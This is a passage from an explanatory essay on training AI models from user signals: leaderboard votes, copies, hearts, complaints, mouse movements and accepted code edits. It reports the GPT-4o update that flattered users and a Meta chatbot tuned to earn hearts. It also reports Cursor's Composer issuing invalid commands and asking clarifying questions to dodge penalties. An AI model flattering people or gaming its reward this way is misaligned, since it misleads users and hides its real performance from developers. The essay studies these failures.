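LMArena replies that the margins of error on these two scores overlap. They do, but a company that picks the higher score benefits from this kind of error. The margins suggest a standard error of about 10 points, in which case the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers' simulations are less helpful, because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, although more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena points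 out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to the site, and LMArena runs the site.

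Developers whose models appear often in the Arena also get more data from it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objects that an AI system judges that test, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would have changed.

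### Who asked the question

On a site like Arena, the person who judges the answers also writes the request. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as a causal problem. Suppose experts ask most of the technical questions and like terse answers. A reward model could learn that technical questions call for terse answers, and so serve beginners badly. More votes from the same visitors wouldn't correct this. The paper recommends that developers deliberately vary the relevant factors when they collect comparisons, instead of relying on whatever requests and drafts are available.

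So far, the clearest causal results from real comparisons come from things that Arena varied at random. Because the site picks the models for each comparison at random, Chen and colleagues could test whether people judge more harshly just after seeing a strong model, and found that they didn't. In the chats that Arena turned into comparisons, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Random selection makes it unlikely that these models were better overall. But users may have chosen that company because they like its style, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a similar model began. Arena subtracts the advantage in both cases, although in the first case it may be subtracting a preference.

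To tell them apart, the site could also choose at random which company's model starts the conversation. To study length, it could randomly show some people a full answer and others a version with the same facts in half the words, and have both groups compare what they see with the same rival draft.

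## Chatbot logs: reading copies, edits, retries and silence

Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so they can't choose between drafts. Instead they copy the answer, edit it, rephrase the question or close the window. Developers want to learn from this behaviour because it is plentiful and comes from people with real tasks, whereas paid raters follow guidelines that may not match what users want. Few users give explicit ratings. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 1 to 3 percent, and adds that these users often have extreme opinions.

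### Thirty copies against eight

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers containing code and 100 containing personal advice. Users like 60 of the code answers and copy 30 of those. They like 80 of the advice answers but copy only 8 of those, because they have little reason to paste advice anywhere. A developer who counts copies in the log will favour code, although users liked the advice more.

Uncopied answers are just as misleading. Users liked 30 of the 70 uncopied code answers (43 percent) and 72 of the 92 uncopied advice answers (78 percent). A reward model that treats a lack of copying as dislike would be wrong about most of the uncopied advice answers.

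Meta has trained a reward model in roughly this way. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot add a heart to about 0.1 percent of messages. The team labelled messages with a heart 1 and all others 0. The hearts were concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. A correct answer about tax could get a low score simply because people rarely add hearts to such answers.

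### Four groups of answers

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called ImplicitRM. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden variables, $Y = Y^* \times T$. $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, and $T$ is 1 if she would copy an answer of this kind that she liked. The two variables define four groups, shown here with the numbers from the example.

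| Group | In the log | Code | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it and copies what she likes | Copy | 30 | 8 |
| Dislikes it but would have copied a good one | Silence | 20 | 2 |
| Likes it but wouldn't copy this kind of answer | Silence | 30 | 72 |
| Dislikes it and wouldn't have copied it anyway | Silence | 20 | 18 |

Let *y* be the estimated chance that the user likes an answer and *t* the estimated chance that she would copy it if she did. Leaving out a small smoothing constant, the chance that she liked an answer she didn't copy is

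$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

For code, this is 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent. Two small neural networks estimate *y* and *t* from the text of the request and the answer. Each round of training uses the current estimates to divide the silent cases among the three groups, then adjusts both networks to fit that division. The vending machine methods fill in missing demand in a similar way.

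Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is correct on average if the group probabilities are correct. But copies alone don't determine those probabilities. For code, the true values, *y* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.5, are stable under the procedure because they predict the right number of copies, but so is any other pair whose product is 0.3, such as *y* = 0.3 and *t* = 1. Both networks read the same text, so separating liking from copying requires assumptions about how each varies with the text.

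The method also assumes that, for a given request and answer, a user's inclination to copy is unrelated to whether she likes the answer. It counts every copy as approval, although someone may copy a bad answer to show a colleague how bad it is.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets that already had ratings, using simulated copy actions instead of real logs. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each method explained, where 1 means all of it.

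| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence treated as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, which several earlier methods also avoid doing. On one safety test, a chatbot trained using the third dataset scored 0.84 with the simplest reward model and 0.93 with ImplicitRM. But the "preferences" in that dataset were ratings of how harmful an answer was, and users don't necessarily prefer the less harmful answer.

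The simulation also gave every good answer in a dataset the same chance of being copied, whatever its subject, so the results don't show whether the method works when people copy code far more readily than advice, as in the earlier example.

### What people write next

A user who writes "that's wrong" gives more information about a reply than one who stops responding. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback messages of this kind in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the Chatbot Arena site, where many visitors were testing the models.

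The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each message after the first. They counted praise, complaints, rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. By this broad definition, 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in the other collection contained feedback. Praise was rare and tended to follow slightly more toxic requests, partly because some users praised a model for doing something it should have refused.

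Feedback is hard to detect automatically. In the fully labelled conversations, an AI classifier found only 36 percent of the messages containing feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. Some messages are ambiguous even to a careful reader. "Now label the y-axis" may be a complaint about a missing label or just the next step. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way to personalise answers using a person's past sessions, assumes that feedback is on average an attempt to get a better answer, but acknowledges that a follow-up may only move the task forward.

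To test whether complaints help with training, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to old requests. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those answers. The table shows the results with 20,000 WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short exercises, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
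|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with answers that take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short exercises and the worst on the detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

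Two later studies got better results from conversations drawn from WildChat. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's follow-up to identify the mistaken words in the first answer. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and calculate how likely it now is to write each word of its original answer. The probability of the extra words falls, and training makes the model less likely to write them next time.

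After training on 14,000 conversations, the model Qwen3-8B improved on all five reported measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. A smaller model gained 8 points on that test but got slightly worse at hard questions, mostly mathematics and coding.

DRIFT uses a complaint only to mark an answer as bad. GPT-4 had labelled about 12 percent of a set of 88,920 WildChat conversations as dissatisfied and 5 percent as satisfied. DRIFT pairs each answer that drew a complaint with a new one from the model in training, and teaches the model to prefer the new one. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 55.1 to 58.4 on WildBench, the test on which Liu and colleagues' models had done better without the complaints. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 12.1 points, but by only 1.8 after a correction for answer length.

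The complaints may not have produced these gains. The researchers also ran DRIFT on a dataset with no user complaints, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and the same model reached 59.3 on WildBench. The benefit may come mostly from teaching a newer model to prefer its own answers to older ones. Replacing the answers that drew complaints with random old answers would help settle this.

### Unhelpful feedback or poor judges

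*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that feedback had looked unhelpful because AI judges can't recognise the improvement. The researchers planted errors in 500 good answers, in four ways each. For example, they deleted the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without a message explaining what was wrong. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real complaints.

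| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge that saw only the request and the two revised answers often preferred the one written without feedback. Even when the complaint was real and only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge picked that answer 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller.

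This is strong evidence for planted errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong. For real complaints, an AI system judged whether an answer had fixed the problem by checking it against the complaint, which favours answers written with knowledge of the complaint. Human checkers agreed well with that system on planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

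The study also offers another possible reason for the conflicting results. The researchers used an AI model to classify real complaints, and it labeled only 48 percent as applying to everyone with the same question. For example, one person who asked for a pasta recipe later said that it should be vegan. That is useful for her next recipe, but a model that learns from it to give everyone vegan pasta has become worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out such personal complaints. Liu and colleagues trained on both kinds, which may partly explain why their models scored lower on WildBench when the training answers took complaints into account, but nobody has tested this by retraining the models without the personal complaints.

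### Mouse movements and gaze

People also move the mouse and look at parts of an answer without writing anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers and estimated their gaze from their webcams. The workers chatted about topics they had picked and, in 695 comparisons, said which of two answers they preferred.

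Reward models that used only the text predicted these preferences about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent, mainly because people spend longer on answers they like and read further into them. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers used all the data to choose the 50 most useful measurements, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every measurement, the model reached 61 percent.

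They then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. An AI judge scored the models' answers out of 10. The average gain over the untrained versions was 0.12 points when the preferences were predicted from text alone, 0.19 with mouse and gaze data, and 0.35 with mouse data but no gaze. Training on the workers' stated preferences gave a gain of only 0.11, but this doesn't show that mouse data is a better guide than asking people. The stated preferences came without a measure of confidence, so the researchers used a different training method for them.

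Part of the mouse signal depends on the page layout. People had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll through a long answer but could read a short one with the pointer anywhere. They also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Changing the size of the box would change the mouse data even if people's preferences stayed the same. Chang and colleagues warn that their results may encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

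### When people approve of the wrong thing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone did. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial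 seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Availability explains only a little of this. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may never have seen a franker one, and the few people who rate answers may differ from the rest. But the company's usual trials also include side-by-side comparisons, and people can prefer the flattering answer even when the frank one is next to it. The larger problem is that people may approve of an answer when they read it but not endorse it a month later, after acting on it. Detecting that would require asking them later or finding evidence of how things turned out, because even a perfect record of the alternatives wouldn't show it.

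The hearts at Meta had a similar effect. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly to earn them, the version with the strongest incentive got 28 percent more hearts in a live test but scored lower on helpfulness. Pushing too hard for hearts also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The problem was treating hearts as the goal, since the reward model predicted them well. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of ten earlier live tests.

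### Accepted edits

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, learns from what programmers do with its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say the model behind its short suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day and is trained on which suggestions people accept or reject. For Composer, the model that makes larger changes, the company can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that training Composer on users' responses increased the rate at which edits stayed in the code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13 percent.

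An edit may stay in the code because the programmer checked it and liked it, or because it stays by default and she hasn't read it. Cursor's figures don't separate the two cases, but a company could do so by randomly choosing which edits to apply automatically and which to hold for approval. Suppose people keep 90 percent of the automatic edits and approve 60 percent of the others. Under the assumptions used for the pension plan, at least 60 percent of the edits are wanted and at least 10 percent are unwanted. Whether the remaining 30 percent stay depends on the default.

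Composer also exposed gaps in the data. Cursor originally discarded cases with invalid commands, so the model began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward. Without those corrections, a log would have shown fewer bad edits only because the model was attempting less.

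### Remembered tastes and order histories

An assistant that remembers its users can turn one ambiguous choice into a lasting assumption. The person who wanted vegan pasta may be vegan, or she may have had a vegan guest that evening. If the assistant stores "vegan" and then offers her only vegan recipes, she will choose vegan recipes, and the log will seem to confirm the guess. OpenAI says memory has made flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

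Shopping assistants have the same problem as the vending machine. Suppose a woman orders oat milk every week, but the shop runs out one week in four and sends soya milk instead. After a year she has received oat milk 39 times and soya milk 13 times. An assistant that learns from deliveries could conclude that she likes a change now and then, and start ordering soya milk when oat milk is in stock. If she doesn't bother to send it back, the assistant could count that as more evidence that she likes the change. If the history also records her orders, the assistant can see that she asked for oat milk all 52 times. Keeping the soya milk shows at most that she prefers it to having no milk, or to the trouble of returning it.

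None of the chatbot studies described here followed people's purchases, so they can't show how often an assistant would make this error. Evidence from shops and vending machines suggests the error could be common, because many customers take a substitute when their first choice is missing.

### Recording, varying, asking and correcting

An assistant could store what it offered along with each choice, including what was in stock, what came first and what it had preselected. This wouldn't interrupt anyone and would prevent the mistake about soya milk. But a record of offers can reveal more than a list of purchases. If an assistant suggested a pregnancy test, the record shows what the assistant had guessed about the user, even if she bought nothing. People who know about such a record may also become more guarded, as they may with stored conversations. The assistant could keep the full record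 on the user's device for a few weeks, then keep only the useful part, such as "chose oat over soya, both in stock".

Records can't show what would have happened with a different default, so the assistant also needs to vary its suggestions. For example, it might preselect nothing in one order out of twenty. For someone who shops weekly, that's only two or three orders a year, far too few to learn much about her. The developer would have to combine data from many users, and would mostly learn how strongly defaults affect people in general. This requires the company to collect records that could otherwise stay on people's devices. Users should also know that the assistant experiments, and it shouldn't experiment when an order involves medicines or food allergies.

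Asking is more direct but takes people's time. Suppose a question takes ten seconds to answer and a wrong assumption takes two minutes to fix. If the answer settles the matter, asking saves time on average when the assistant has more than about an 8 percent chance of being wrong. It should therefore ask whether the vegan recipe was for a guest before it changes every future recipe, but not before it suggests one more. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make people less satisfied. Composer's clarifying questions show another risk, that a model may ask to avoid blame.

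A developer can limit interruptions by asking only a small random sample of users whether they liked an answer. In the example of code and advice, 400 replies about each would estimate the shares who liked them, 60 and 80 percent, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Comparing those shares with the copies shows that users copy half of the code they like and a tenth of the advice, so inverse propensity weighting would count each later copy of code as 2 and each copy of advice as 10. The survey provides the information that ImplicitRM lacks, as long as the people who reply resemble those who ignore the question. The developer doesn't need to store names with the replies.

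Users can also correct an assistant if it has a page showing what it has inferred and why, for example "prefers soya milk, because you received it 13 times". The woman would see the error at once and could delete it. The page interrupts only people who open it, but many errors will go unread, so the assistant shouldn't treat an uncorrected entry as confirmed. The page is also a privacy risk on a shared computer, where a partner might read "looking for a divorce lawyer". Deleting an entry does little good if the assistant keeps the records of the deliveries behind it and draws the same conclusion the following week.
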